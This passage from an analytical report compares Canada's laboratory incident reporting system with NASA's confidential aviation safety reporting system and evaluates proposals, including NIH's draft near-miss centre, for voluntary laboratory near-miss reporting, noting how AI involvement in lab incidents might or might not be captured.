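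| Communication | None, or unclear | 25% |
| Other | Anything else | 15% |

The question about safeguards is unusual. A laboratory that says an incident could have been worse must also say what prevented the worse outcome: engineering, such as a sealed centrifuge cup; an administrative control, such as a checklist; or a person, such as an alert colleague. LINC collects these answers only after an exposure, not after a near miss.

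### Where software or AI could appear

The 2017 guideline's only explicit option for software is "automation or computerization", an engineering safeguard that a laboratory can tick if a device kept people away from dangerous or error-prone work. The list of causes has no matching option, so an analyst could count the accidents that automation made less serious but not those it helped to cause. PHAC amended the form in 2018, but none of the categories in the 2024 results explicitly covers software or AI.

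Incidents involving AI would still fit several general categories. If the technician had followed a chatbot's wrong instructions for diluting disinfectant, the laboratory could tick the option for staff following a procedure that was not correct for the task. This is more informative than "no deviation", which would be the answer on NIH's draft template, but it doesn't show who or what wrote the procedure. A robot that dropped a plate would fit under equipment, and a misleading screen would fit under human factors.

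Details of any AI involvement would have to come from free text. The form's boxes for explaining a root cause apply only to agents that are security-sensitive or in risk groups 3 and 4, but 64 per cent of the known agents in exposure incidents in 2024 were in risk group 2. For those, a laboratory that thought to mention AI could do so in its description of events, under "other factors" or in the closing notes.

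PHAC might also learn about a laboratory's use of AI before an accident, because licence holders must give notice before they change equipment or procedures in a way that could affect containment. A laboratory about to install an AI-controlled robot inside a cabinet might have to describe it in an "other" report. A new AI-written protocol for pipetting at the bench would probably not require notice, because it is unlikely to affect containment.

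Analysts can search the free-text descriptions for signs of AI involvement. Tran and colleagues counted the words in 70 of the 71 descriptions from 2024. The most frequent were "plate", "biological safety cabinet" and "tube". The words they charted also include the names of two instruments for identifying microbes, so reporters evidently mention machines when the machines seem relevant. A similar search for the names of AI products would find some cases but could miss others, because a technician who took a protocol from a chatbot might describe it simply as "the protocol".

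If PHAC added a tick-box for AI involvement to LINC, reports of it could jump without any change in the laboratories. Something similar may have happened after March 2018, when LINC added several questions with specific examples of human factors. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, report that human factors rose from 13 per cent of all cited causes in 2017 to 22 per cent in 2018, and they think the new questions may explain the rise. Over the same year, the share for standard operating procedures dropped from 36 to 22 per cent, and it has stayed near that level since. Balbontin and colleagues suggest that laboratories had improved their procedures, but the timing fits the change to the form at least as well, since reporters who once blamed the protocol now had a list of human errors to choose from.

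### What the reports show

In 2024 LINC received 185 reports: 102 of exposures, 67 of non-exposures and 16 of other events. After investigation, 71 exposure incidents remained, affecting 132 people. These incidents included one confirmed LAI, caused by *Staphylococcus aureus*, and two suspected ones. There were 67.5 exposure incidents per 1,000 active licences, compared with 61.5 in 2023 and an average of 55.5 from 2016 to 2023. The 2024 rate was not significantly different from that average in statistical terms.

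| Sector, 2024 | Active licences | Exposure incidents | People affected | Incidents per 1,000 licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 42 | 11 | 22 | 261.9 |
| Veterinary and animal health | 17 | 3 | 3 | 176.5 |
| Hospital | 166 | 26 | 63 | 156.6 |
| Academic | 221 | 24 | 19 | 108.6 |
| Other government | 48 | 1 | 1 | 20.8 |
| Private industry | 523 | 6 | 24 | 11.5 |
| Environmental health | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
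| Do-it-yourself biology | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The academic row has fewer people than incidents, which should be impossible if every incident exposed someone. The most likely explanation is that some follow-up reports are missing. Laboratories record the people affected in the follow-up report, and when there wasn't one, Tran and colleagues used the first notice. If so, the true total is a little above 132.

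About two thirds of the incidents happened during microbiology work, which involves handling, isolating or analysing live microbes. Research on live animals was second, at 8.5 per cent. Laboratories could choose more than one type of occurrence for each incident, and problems with procedures were the most common (22 mentions), followed by needles and other sharps (17), spills (16) and protective equipment (16).

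In many of the procedural cases, the written descriptions show that staff were examining cultures on an open bench without knowing that they contained a dangerous organism. Staff commonly wore gloves and laboratory coats, but masks and eye protection were less common. Nearly half of the people affected worked in hospitals, and three quarters were technicians, with a median of 8.5 years' experience. Many answers to a question about AI would therefore come from diagnostic laboratories, as with the American select-agent reports.

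The figure of 62 per cent for human factors needs careful interpretation. Laboratories cited an average of 2.35 causes per incident, so a slip is often listed alongside a poor procedure, an equipment fault or missing training. The category is also broad. Balbontin and colleagues explain that it includes both a worker who departs from a procedure and a manager who allows too little time to do the job safely. These problems need different remedies, but a published total that combines them makes it easy to look no further than the worker's actions, as Manuele warned.

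From 2016 to 2022, LINC received 928 reports, of which PHAC retained 361 exposure incidents, 355 non-exposure incidents and 111 other events. The exposure incidents affected 781 people, 96 per cent of whom did not develop an infection. Reporters rated 84 per cent of these incidents as negligible or minor, which may understate their severity. The guideline gives the need for preventive treatment as an example of a "moderate" incident, and 28 per cent of the people affected received such treatment within a week, but reporters rated only 12 per cent of incidents as moderate. A few incidents that each affected many people could account for the difference.

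Infections are so rare that even a national system provides few to study. A study summarised in the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Laboratory-Acquired Infection Risk Factors* (2025) used LINC data from 2016 to 2023 to compare eight infection incidents with 354 other exposures. The odds of infection were about 4.5 times as high where protective equipment had failed or was inadequate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 19.28, so the effect could be anything from negligible to very large. The agency's summary also lists human factors, sharps and procedures as contributing to infections, but none of the three had a statistically significant association in the main analysis. Because the study compares only people who were already exposed, it can suggest why some of them fell ill but not why the exposures happened. Eight cases were too few to establish whether sharps matter,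 and they could not reveal the effect of AI in the one or two incidents where it might have been involved.

### One form, one count of licences

Because every licence holder answers the same questions, analysts can compare a hospital with a university or one year with another. They also know the amount of activity, so they can calculate incident rates. Neither American system offers this across all the laboratories that report to it. The Government of Canada has also offered incident data for download since June 2025.

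A licence is a crude unit for comparing incident rates because it could belong to a company with two employees or to a hospital where dozens of people handle cultures every day. Private industry holds half of all licences and has about a ninth of the academic rate. Its laboratories may be safer, do less hands-on work or report less. LINC has no data on workforce size, hours worked or the number of experiments, which would help to decide between these explanations, and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. If AI led a laboratory to run ten times as many experiments, the rate per licence would not adjust for the increase.

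The other gap is near misses, of which LINC receives mostly one kind. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Most common pathogens in non-exposure incidents* lists 500 pathogens and toxins that laboratories reported from 2016 to 2024. Just over half were tuberculosis bacteria, nearly all from hospitals. Typically, a laboratory equipped for less dangerous organisms had unexpectedly grown the bacteria from a patient's sample. These incidents are near misses because people could have inhaled the bacteria, but the number of reports depends heavily on how many patients turn out to have tuberculosis. The agency may ask for an investigation report but does not always require one.

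Other near misses enter the system because laboratories mistakenly report them as exposures. In 2024, laboratories reported 31 exposures that PHAC later ruled out. Some involved harmless organisms or fell outside the law, but in others an investigation found that nobody could have been infected. Once a laboratory selects "ruled out", the 2017 guideline requires no further information, so the system may not record the causes of these near misses or the safeguards involved.

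Voluntary reports do not fill this gap. The Public Health Agency of Canada has accepted them since November 2021, and its *Voluntary Incident Reporting* gives a total of 213. They concern exposures and other incidents the law does not cover, such as those involving raw samples, risk group 1 organisms or exempt facilities. If a glove tears or a cabinet alarm fails to sound in a licensed laboratory, the event stays in that laboratory's own records. An inspector may read them, but other laboratories cannot learn from them.

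Few other countries have a similar system. Britain's Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations (RIDDOR) are general workplace-safety rules, but they cover some near misses that Canada's law does not. Employers must report an incident that could have released a biological agent likely to cause severe human illness, even if nothing escaped. According to Tran and colleagues, Singapore requires infections, illnesses, adverse events and incidents involving certain agents or toxins to be reported to its Ministry of Health. Australia's national scheme is also limited to listed agents. The Australian CDC's *SSBA Guideline 2* (2026) sets a firm deadline of two business days after discovery for reporting accidental releases, losses, thefts and cases in which an agent affects a person.

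## How aviation's confidential reporting system works

In October 1974 an American airline crew had a near miss, but the lesson stayed inside the company. Six weeks later a crew from another airline made the same mistake and 92 people died. The US government responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has since received more than 2.3 million reports. In Canada today, the lesson from a laboratory near miss, such as a torn glove, stays inside the laboratory where it happened.

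### From TWA 514 to a neutral receiver

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, and everyone on board died. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and gone down to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe.

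Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place, at night, and had narrowly missed the mountain. According to *ASRS*, a NASA paper from about 2002, the United pilots realised their mistake only after landing. They reported it to the company's new internal reporting programme, and United warned all its pilots. But no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines.

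The National Transportation Safety Board recommended a national incident reporting system, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, launched one on 30 April 1975. It soon recognised that people would not trust it with reports of their mistakes, because it also fines pilots and suspends their certificates. The FAA therefore asked NASA, the US aeronautics and space agency, to receive the reports. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and its researchers wanted the data to study human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), and NASA began operating the system on 15 April 1976. The FAA still provides most of the money.

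### From report to record

Anyone can report to ASRS, and there are separate forms for pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. The top part of each form, the identity strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details. The reporter describes the event below it in their own words. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the report then goes through these stages:

1. Staff stamp it with the date and time of receipt.
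2. Two analysts read it within five working days. They sort it by type, decide how much more work it needs and look for hazards that call for an alert.
3. Staff group reports of the same event, so that a captain's and a controller's accounts of one near collision form a single record.
4. If a report merits full analysis, an analyst codes it using standard categories and may telephone the reporter to clear up anything uncertain.
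5. Staff return the identity strip to the reporter and remove identifying details from the record.
6. After a final check of the coding, the record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original report.

The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they know what to ask when they call. They also choose which reports enter the public database. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20 per cent do, although NASA keeps a broad classification of every report. Searches of the database therefore miss most reports, as well as any incident that nobody chose to report.

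One of the 50 records in NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) came from a drone pilot in a search-and-rescue team, who had given a short demonstration at a conference. Nothing went wrong, but the pilot reread the team's authorisation at home and found that it covered only their own county. The public record gives the month, a six-hour window for the flight, the drone's model and height, and the pilot's 15,000 hours of flying experience, but replaces the nearest airport's name with "ZZZ". The analyst called the pilot back, learned nothing new, and listed both human factors and "chart or publication" as contributing factors. Someone who attended the conference could probably still guess who wrote the report, just as colleagues could guess who wrote one from the job titles in NIH's template.

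When analysts find a hazard, they send an alert without identifying details to an organization that can act on it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA. Alert Bulletins cover urgent hazards, and For Your Information notices cover less urgent ones. NASA also discusses some hazards with the FAA in a monthly teleconference.

NASA received about 400 reports a month when the system was new. It now receives that many in a working day.

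| Year | Reports to ASRS |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 126,000 |

The 2025 figure comes from NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a filing that uses the number of reports received up to 1 September to estimate the upper end of the annual total. The filing also puts the cost of processing at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

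NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026, according to its *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 48 per cent of them and mechanics only 2 per cent, so NASA receives far more information about problems in the cockpit than about problems in maintenance.

### What the reporter gets in return

Federal regulations protect reporters by barring the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, unless the information concerns an accident or a crime (14 CFR 91.25). The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports, and says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

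That rule is no help if the FAA learns of the mistake another way, for example from radar. For those cases the FAA offers a waiver of penalty, which it sets out in Advisory Circular 00-46F. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend their certificate if they meet all of these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
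- It did not involve a crime, an accident or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of aviation law or regulations during the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they delivered or posted a written report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they became aware of it or should have done.

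NASA's August 2026 newsletter included a report from a pilot who was flying alone up the Californian coast. The pilot called air traffic control at least four times without an answer, descended to pass beneath the controlled airspace around Monterey, and strayed half a mile into it for about a minute. The FAA cannot use that report against the pilot, but if radar had recorded the aircraft, it could still have opened a case from the radar data. A pilot with a clean record could then produce the time-stamped identity strip and avoid a fine or suspension. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so only the reporter has proof of who filed the report.

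The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, so it would not have applied if the pilot had cut the corner on purpose. If the aircraft had hit another one, NASA would have sent the report to the NTSB and the FAA with the pilot's name on it. NASA also sends reports of crimes, with names included, to the Justice Department and the FAA. A reporter who misjudges what counts as an accident could therefore lose both confidentiality and protection.

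The waiver is narrower than NASA's term for it, "immunity", suggests. The FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, and that finding would rule out another waiver for the next five years. Pilots can report any number of mistakes, but they cannot count on escaping a penalty for each one. The waiver is FAA policy, not a regulation like section 91.25, and it does not limit what employers can do. It also does not cover air traffic controllers who have their own reporting programme.

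*Biological Laboratories* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, drew lessons for laboratories from aviation, nuclear power and health care, and concluded that strong legal protections and incentives encourage people to report. The drone records suggest that these protections and incentives also affect what people report. About 20 of the 50 describe a drone pilot flying without the right authorisation, inside restricted airspace or above the permitted height. These pilots may well have wanted to warn others, but they also had good reason to want a receipt that would help them claim a waiver of penalties. The waiver gives no incentive to a mechanic who notices a confusing label before it misleads anyone, because that mechanic has broken no rule.

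### Reporting to the employer instead

Airline employees can also report through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which individual companies run under agreements with the FAA. FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to Support Corporate Safety Management* (2026) describes a review committee with one representative each from management, the employees or their union, and the FAA. The committee decides whether to accept each report and may consider how promptly the employee sent it. The program aims to correct the problem without punishing the employee.

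| | ASRS | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Employees of a participating company |
| Who handles the report | NASA | The company and a committee that includes an FAA inspector |
| What can follow | An alert, a public record, research | Corrective action within the company |
| Main weakness | NASA cannot order a fix | Other companies may never hear of the problem |

ASAP protects only individuals. A company that discovers its own violation must use a separate disclosure process. In January 2026 the FAA made the programme easier to adopt by letting a corporation cover all its employees with a single agreement.

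A company committee knows its own aircraft, routes and manuals, so it can design a suitable remedy and make sure people carry it out. NASA's paper on confidential reporting lists the drawbacks: fear of legal liability can distort an investigation, employees may withhold information, and managers may be tempted to suppress information that makes the company look bad. Even an honest and competent company programme can fail as United's did in 1974, when the warning went only to United's pilots.

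Airlines now reduce that last risk by forwarding reports to NASA electronically. In NASA's 2025 estimate, 107,100 of 126,000 reports (85 per cent) would come through airlines and the other 18,900 directly from the people who wrote them. NASA's independence from the regulator still matters to all these reporters, but employers see the reports sent through airlines before NASA does. Direct reporting remains essential for anyone who doesn't trust their employer, and for private pilots, who have no employer to report to.

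### Hazards that reports exposed

The best evidence that ASRS improves safety comes from individual hazards fixed after an alert. In 2023 NASA passed on a concern about markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it nearer the runway edge so that nobody would mistake that stretch of pavement for one in use. An alert the same year concerned two charts, one of them for controllers, that showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting to proceed. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and expected to have the charts corrected by October.

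In both cases, a report led to a remedy without a crash having to happen first. However, NASA chose these examples to illustrate its success, so they do not show how often an alert leads to a fix. The abstract of the first quarterly report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, gives a better indication. In its first three months, the system received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alert bulletins, 108 of which received responses. A response may be no more than an acknowledgement, but a rate of 83 per cent suggests that the FAA and others took the new system seriously.

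In that first quarter NASA issued about one alert for every 11 reports. In June 2026 it issued 35 alerts, or one for every 343 reports. The early reports may have included a backlog of hazards that pilots had complained about for years, while many of today's describe the reporter's own mistake or repeat a known problem. Whatever the reason, a system that receives 30 times as many reports does not find proportionally more urgent hazards.

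NASA can publicize a reported hazard but cannot require anyone to remove it. Its August 2026 newsletter includes a report from a controller who handles approaches to Teterboro, a busy airport near New York. A small aircraft that was not in radio contact with the controller had crossed the final approach on a collision course with a jet. The controller begged "any entity that cares about safety" to review the approach, and wrote that colleagues had been complaining about it for years. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* explains that ASRS does not monitor or demand corrective action, because taking sides could make people less willing to report.

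NASA also makes larger claims for ASRS, calling it "key" to the evolution of crew resource management, the training that teaches crews to communicate and share decisions. It credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight, and with a part in the origins of the system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. These claims are plausible, since thousands of accounts of distraction and misunderstanding would be useful to anyone designing such measures. But NASA runs ASRS, and it does not separate the reports' contribution from those of crash investigators, airlines and other researchers. It concedes that the accidents and incidents prevented are "unknowable".

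Users value the system. When NASA asked for comments on it in 2025, it received 640, and they were overwhelmingly supportive. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA, had encouraged pilots to comment, so the response is better evidence of loyalty and trust than of lives saved. Still, a voluntary system could not have lasted 50 years without that trust.

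### Why the reports cannot give rates

NASA warns everyone who receives ASRS data that they cannot infer how common a problem is from the number of reports, because reporting is voluntary. NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, but it does not know whether those are more than half of all such events or a tiny fraction. If one area produces more reports of near collisions than another, its pilots may be more aware of ASRS. Dividing the reports by the number of flights would not solve this, because the number of unreported events would still be unknown.

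NASA does think a count of reports gives a minimum number of events, so 881 reports of aircraft off course would mean that at least 881 such events had happened. That is roughly right, but only if staff have merged duplicate reports and the reporters were correct about what they saw. NASA does not verify the accounts, and others have little chance to do so once it has removed the reporter's identity. In the set of drone records, one pilot reported a near collision with what could have been a kite, and another with an unknown object. Counting both as drones could make the minimum too high.

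Changes in the number of reports over time are as ambiguous in aviation as they are in the laboratory figures. In AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA welcomed the surge of reports in 2023 as a good sign and compared it with 2020. But far fewer aircraft were flying in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and the final total for 2023 was slightly below that for 2019. A fall in reports can also be interpreted as good news. According to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review*, monthly ASAP reports from its 292 participating members fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggested seasonal effects, better safety and effective training as explanations, but acknowledged that people might also be reporting less.

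NASA considers the narratives the most valuable part of ASRS because they explain why something happened. One clear report of two conflicting charts is enough for an analyst to know that they should be corrected. To learn whether charting errors are becoming more common, the analyst would need a source that captures errors whether or not anyone reports them, such as a regular audit of the charts.

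### Why fewer accidents do not prove the case

Flying has become much safer since 1976. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes a fall in both private and commercial accidents over the past 20 years, even though flying hours rose continuously. ASRS grew over the same period, but its effect is hard to separate from that of many other changes that could have reduced accidents, including better engines, simulators, navigation and weather forecasting.

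It is hard to isolate the effect of ASRS on crashes like TWA 514. In the mid-1970s the FAA also began to require airliners to carry ground-proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft is dangerously close to terrain. The alarm, the reporting system and clearer approach procedures could each have contributed to any later drop in the number of airliners flying into mountains. ASRS opened to the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of American airlines without it to serve as a comparison.

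Britain adopted a similar system in 1982, Canada in 1985, Brazil in 1997 and France in 2000. Because the dates differ, a researcher could check whether accident rates fell faster after each launch than in countries that did not yet have a system. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because a government that sets up a reporting system may tighten other safety rules at the same time, and a lesson from an American report can prevent a crash in a country that has no system of its own.

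Fatal accidents are also too rare for a few years' figures to show whether reporting improves safety. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), airliners had 12 fatal accidents in 2025, down from 15 the year before, but deaths on board rose from 268 to 420. Whether the year was safer depends on which figure is used, and neither figure measures the effect of reporting.

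Counts of more frequent events are also hard to interpret. The FAA counted nine severe runway incursions, in which a collision was narrowly avoided or was a significant possibility, in fiscal 2024. According to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, the number then rose by 44 per cent, which would make about 13. ASRS was receiving more reports than ever during that increase, but neither the increase nor the long fall in accidents proves whether reporting works. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no integrated approach to analysing its data on runway incursions.

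## Voluntary near-miss reporting for laboratories

In most laboratories, safety officers learn of a torn glove or a splash only if someone tells them, whereas radar can show that an aircraft has strayed into the wrong airspace even if the pilot doesn't report it. Surveys suggest that laboratory workers often don't report such incidents, even where a rule requires it. Auditors, researchers and now NIH have proposed voluntary reporting like aviation's, with protection for those who report.

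### What required reports miss

Counts of laboratory infections often start from scientific journals, which contain only the cases someone chose to write up. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports that the global investigation Chatham House described found 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. That is about 14 a year worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Canada's mandatory system alone recorded about one infection incident a year, and Canada surely has less than a fourteenth of the world's laboratories. The published cases include six escapes of the SARS virus in Singapore, Taiwan and China. Doctors were looking out for SARS, so those infections were likely to be noticed, whereas a technician who catches *Salmonella* in the laboratory may assume it came from food.

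This gap is old. The American microbiologist Robert Pike, who collected cases in the mid-twentieth century, found that only 64 per cent had been published, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*.

Anonymous surveys uncover accidents that were previously unknown. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes one in Belgium, covering 2007 to 2012, that found many such accidents and extrapolated to roughly 1,000 "possible events" a year. The estimate includes hospital laboratories, and "possible" is a loose category. Even if nine in ten of these events were trivial, that would leave 100 a year in a small country.

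A Kenyan survey from 2014 and 2015 suggests that laboratory workers are more likely to report some kinds of incident than others. Of 116 workers, 89 had experienced an incident such as a spill, a needle injury or inhaling hazardous gas, and only 63 per cent of those 89 had reported it. *Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya* puts the odds of reporting about three times as high for injuries from needles and other sharps. This may be because an injured worker might need treatment, whereas a spill can be wiped up. Only 22 per cent of the workers worked at a facility with a system for reporting exposures, so many of the others may have had nowhere to send a report.

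Better-regulated countries have the same problem. For *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, Manheim sent 19 questions in January 2020 to the mailing list of ABSA International, a professional association for biosafety staff. Sixty biosafety officers gave usable answers, and 41 of them oversaw at least one BSL-3 laboratory. Ninety-seven per cent said their laboratories had to report exposures to at least some pathogens, but 63 per cent said the reports did not usually leave the institution. Even among the officers with BSL-3 laboratories, only 34 per cent sent any reports to a national agency.

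Near misses were even less visible to outsiders. Of the 60 officers, 49 said that reporting them was an internal policy or good practice. Only two said that the law required it, and four kept no such records. One officer, whose institution encourages staff to report every near miss, guessed that staff report far fewer than 5 per cent of them overall, but "perhaps above 95%" of those involving the most dangerous pathogens, such as select agents.

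Of the officers, 82 per cent agreed that workers understood how reporting protected their own safety, so lack of awareness does not seem to be the main obstacle. The same proportion agreed that workers had significant reasons not to report. Of those 49 officers, 59 per cent named loss of funding, 51 per cent job loss, 51 per cent the difficulty of reporting and 49 per cent social pressure.

These percentages are rough. Manheim estimates a response rate of about 8.7 per cent, and most of those who gave a location were in the United States. No one reported overseeing a BSL-4 laboratory, but Manheim suspects that some officers deliberately left that question blank, partly because so few of these laboratories exist that an answer could identify them. The officers were also describing other people's fears, and a technician might have named the biosafety officer as another reason for not reporting.

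Managers and governments have their own reasons for not reporting. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* mentions embarrassment, intrusive scrutiny and damage to reputation, and points out that no country wants to appear on a list of places where laboratory leaks started outbreaks.

### What GAO recommended in 2010

To address some of these fears, GAO's 2010 review advised Congress that any national reporting system for biological laboratories should be voluntary and open to every worker, and should cover hazards and near misses as well as accidents. Workers would describe events in their own words and could choose whether to report to their employer or to an outside body. GAO now lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented, because Congress took no action.

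GAO also advised CDC and APHIS to lower the select-agent system's threshold for reporting, offer limited immunity to those who report, and share the safety data more widely. GAO records this advice as implemented, but the actions it lists are workshops, an analysis of Form 3 reports and a pilot international database, which all concern the use and sharing of data. None of them lowers the threshold or offers immunity, the changes most likely to prompt people to report near misses.

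Lowering the reporting threshold and offering immunity work best together. If CDC and APHIS required reports of torn gloves and failed alarms but kept the present penalties, they would mainly create more ways for a laboratory to break the law. Immunity under the present threshold would protect people who report releases, but the agencies would still learn little about the events that precede them.

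### An anonymous system in Berlin

The Department of Experimental Neurology at the Charité hospital in Berlin has about 100 students, researchers and technicians. It first put printed error forms in all its laboratories, but few came back. Staff said that the forms did not protect their anonymity and that they feared punishment. The department then wrote its own reporting system, a free web program called LabCIRS (Dirnagl, Przesdzing and colleagues, 2016, *A Laboratory Critical Incident and Error Reporting System for Experimental Biomedicine*).

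Anyone on the department's network can file a report, in German or English, and attach a photograph. The program collects no personal information, because in a group of 100 even a job title could identify someone. A reviewer receives an email, rates the risk and decides whether anything needs fixing immediately. Each month a group of scientists, students and technicians discusses the reports and agrees on preventive measures. Everyone then hears about relevant errors and remedies at a weekly meeting and in a monthly email.

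From early 2014 to mid-2016 the department received one or two reports a month. These typically described an injury from a sharp object, a mislabelled chemical, a mix-up in assigning animals to experimental groups, or data lost when an instrument failed to save it. Dirnagl and colleagues report that every one led to some change, such as clearer labels or a revised procedure.

The Berlin system receives 12 to 24 reports a year from about 100 people. In 2024, registered select-agent laboratories reported about one release for every 107 people with approved access. The Berlin system accepts a much wider range of events, many of which threaten only an experiment, so the rates can't be used to judge which laboratories are safer. The difference shows how much more people will report when the threshold is low and they aren't asked for their names.

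At first, about half the reporters asked the department not to share their account beyond the quality management team. For more than a year up to mid-2016, every reporter agreed to let others read their account. Dirnagl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of growing trust, which is plausible, although some of the more nervous staff may have stopped reporting.

They are convinced the system made the laboratory safer but concede they cannot prove it, and they doubt a controlled experiment is possible. A large university could probably run one by introducing the program in its departments in random order. Inspectors who don't know which departments have the program would count hazards in every department, such as unlabelled bottles and expired filters. Unlike infections, these hazards are common enough to compare.

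The Berlin department spends about 40 minutes analysing, discussing and communicating each report, so most laboratories could run a similar system. But the reviewer cannot ask an anonymous reporter for missing details, such as which bottle was mislabelled. The reviewer may also be a principal investigator, who might recognise the writer or be responsible for the problem. Like United's system in 1974, a department's own system does not warn anyone outside the organisation, even if the cause is a weak seal on a common model of centrifuge.

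*Investment in biosafety and biosecurity* (Blacksell, Summermatter and colleagues, 2023) argues for sharing such lessons worldwide. It proposes a "transparent global reporting system" that would build on national ones, assign no blame and apply lessons from the nuclear and aircraft industries. It also calls for laboratories to document near misses. It does not explain how the system could be transparent and still protect a laboratory from blame, and NIH's draft has the same problem.

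### NIH's proposed near-miss centre

NIH's answer is the National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center, which the draft policy defines as a federally funded research and development centre. This is a research organisation that the government funds and an outside body, such as a university, runs under contract. For example, the California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. This arrangement could put some distance between the people who read the reports and the officials who award grants, much as NASA stands between pilots and the FAA.

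The centre would "independently aggregate, de-identify, and analyze" data on incidents, near misses and anomalies. NIH says the purpose is to advance the "metascience" of biosafety, meaning research into how well safety practices work. The proposal partly resembles GAO's but is narrower or less specific in some respects.

| | GAO's advice, 2010 | NIH's draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any laboratory worker | Institutions |
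| Who receives reports | The employer or an outside body | The centre |
| Format | The worker's own words, online or by post | Not stated; institutions choose which scientific details to share |
| Protection | Strong protection for reporters, removal of identities, other incentives | Removal of personal and institutional identities; no NIH action on enforcement or funding unless there was an environmental release or an LAI |
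| Return of lessons | Feedback, and a body to send data and advice to all laboratories | Analysis, with no stated duty to send out warnings |
| Checks on the system | Continuing evaluation | Not stated |

The draft says that institutions are "authorized and encouraged" to submit reports, but it does not mention individual workers. A graduate student who has watched a supervisor repeatedly open centrifuge rotors on the bench would therefore have to persuade the university to report it, and the university might prefer to handle it quietly. NIH could add a sentence allowing workers to report directly, as NASA's system does.

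The draft is also vague about who would create the centre. The passage inviting reports comes at the end of a section on the duties of principal investigators. The next section lists NIH's duties, from reviewing incident reports to publishing an annual summary, but these do not include setting up, funding or supervising the centre. This may be a drafting error, since the definition says that the policy establishes the centre. But the draft gives no opening date, operator or form for near-miss reports, so nobody can yet tell whether the centre would ask about AI.

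A less obvious problem is that the confidential reports would not replace any mandatory ones. Suppose the committee's approval requires a technician to open centrifuge rotors inside a cabinet. The technician forgets and opens one on the bench, but no tube has cracked and nothing escapes. Other laboratories could learn from this near miss, but it may also be a compliance violation, which the institution would have to report to NIH and describe on its public website.

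NIH promises not to use "the voluntarily submitted data" against the institution, but it could still act on the mandatory report. NIH could offer something like the FAA's waiver by letting institutions report minor, unintended departures from approved conditions only to the centre, as long as they had corrected them and nobody was exposed. Without such a waiver, institutions would get the least protection for near misses in which somebody broke a rule. Those may be a large share of near misses, since Canadian laboratories often cite problems with procedures after an exposure.

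### What safety staff and campaigners asked for

NIH consulted widely before publishing the draft, and some groups raised incident reporting. NIH (2026) summarises a meeting in February with members of the Campus Safety Health & Environmental Management Association, which represents safety staff in higher education. One comment was that anonymous reporting would encourage people to report "in a non-punitive way", and another was that an online portal would help. These were individual opinions, not the association's position. The draft only partly meets the first suggestion, because it offers confidentiality to institutions instead of anonymity to workers.

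ABSA International (2026) told NIH in March that it supported transparency and learning from incidents. It also asked NIH to base its reporting criteria on risk, arguing that reports of minimal-risk exposures are burdensome, may add little nationally and can stay with the institution. A voluntary centre fits that request quite well, since it could collect minor events without requiring anyone to report them.

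Biosafety professionals disagreed in the comments that ABSA attached to its letter. One wanted to find out whether some institutions under-report, but saw no need for legislation like Canada's. Another, whose comment received nine likes, wanted NIH to consider institutions' safety practices and their responses to lapses when it awards grants. That would reward institutions that take safety seriously, but it could also make them more reluctant to admit lapses. Loss of funding was already the fear that officers named most often in 2020. A third, whose comment also received nine likes, argued that NIH is a funder without regulatory authority and should leave oversight to agencies that have it.

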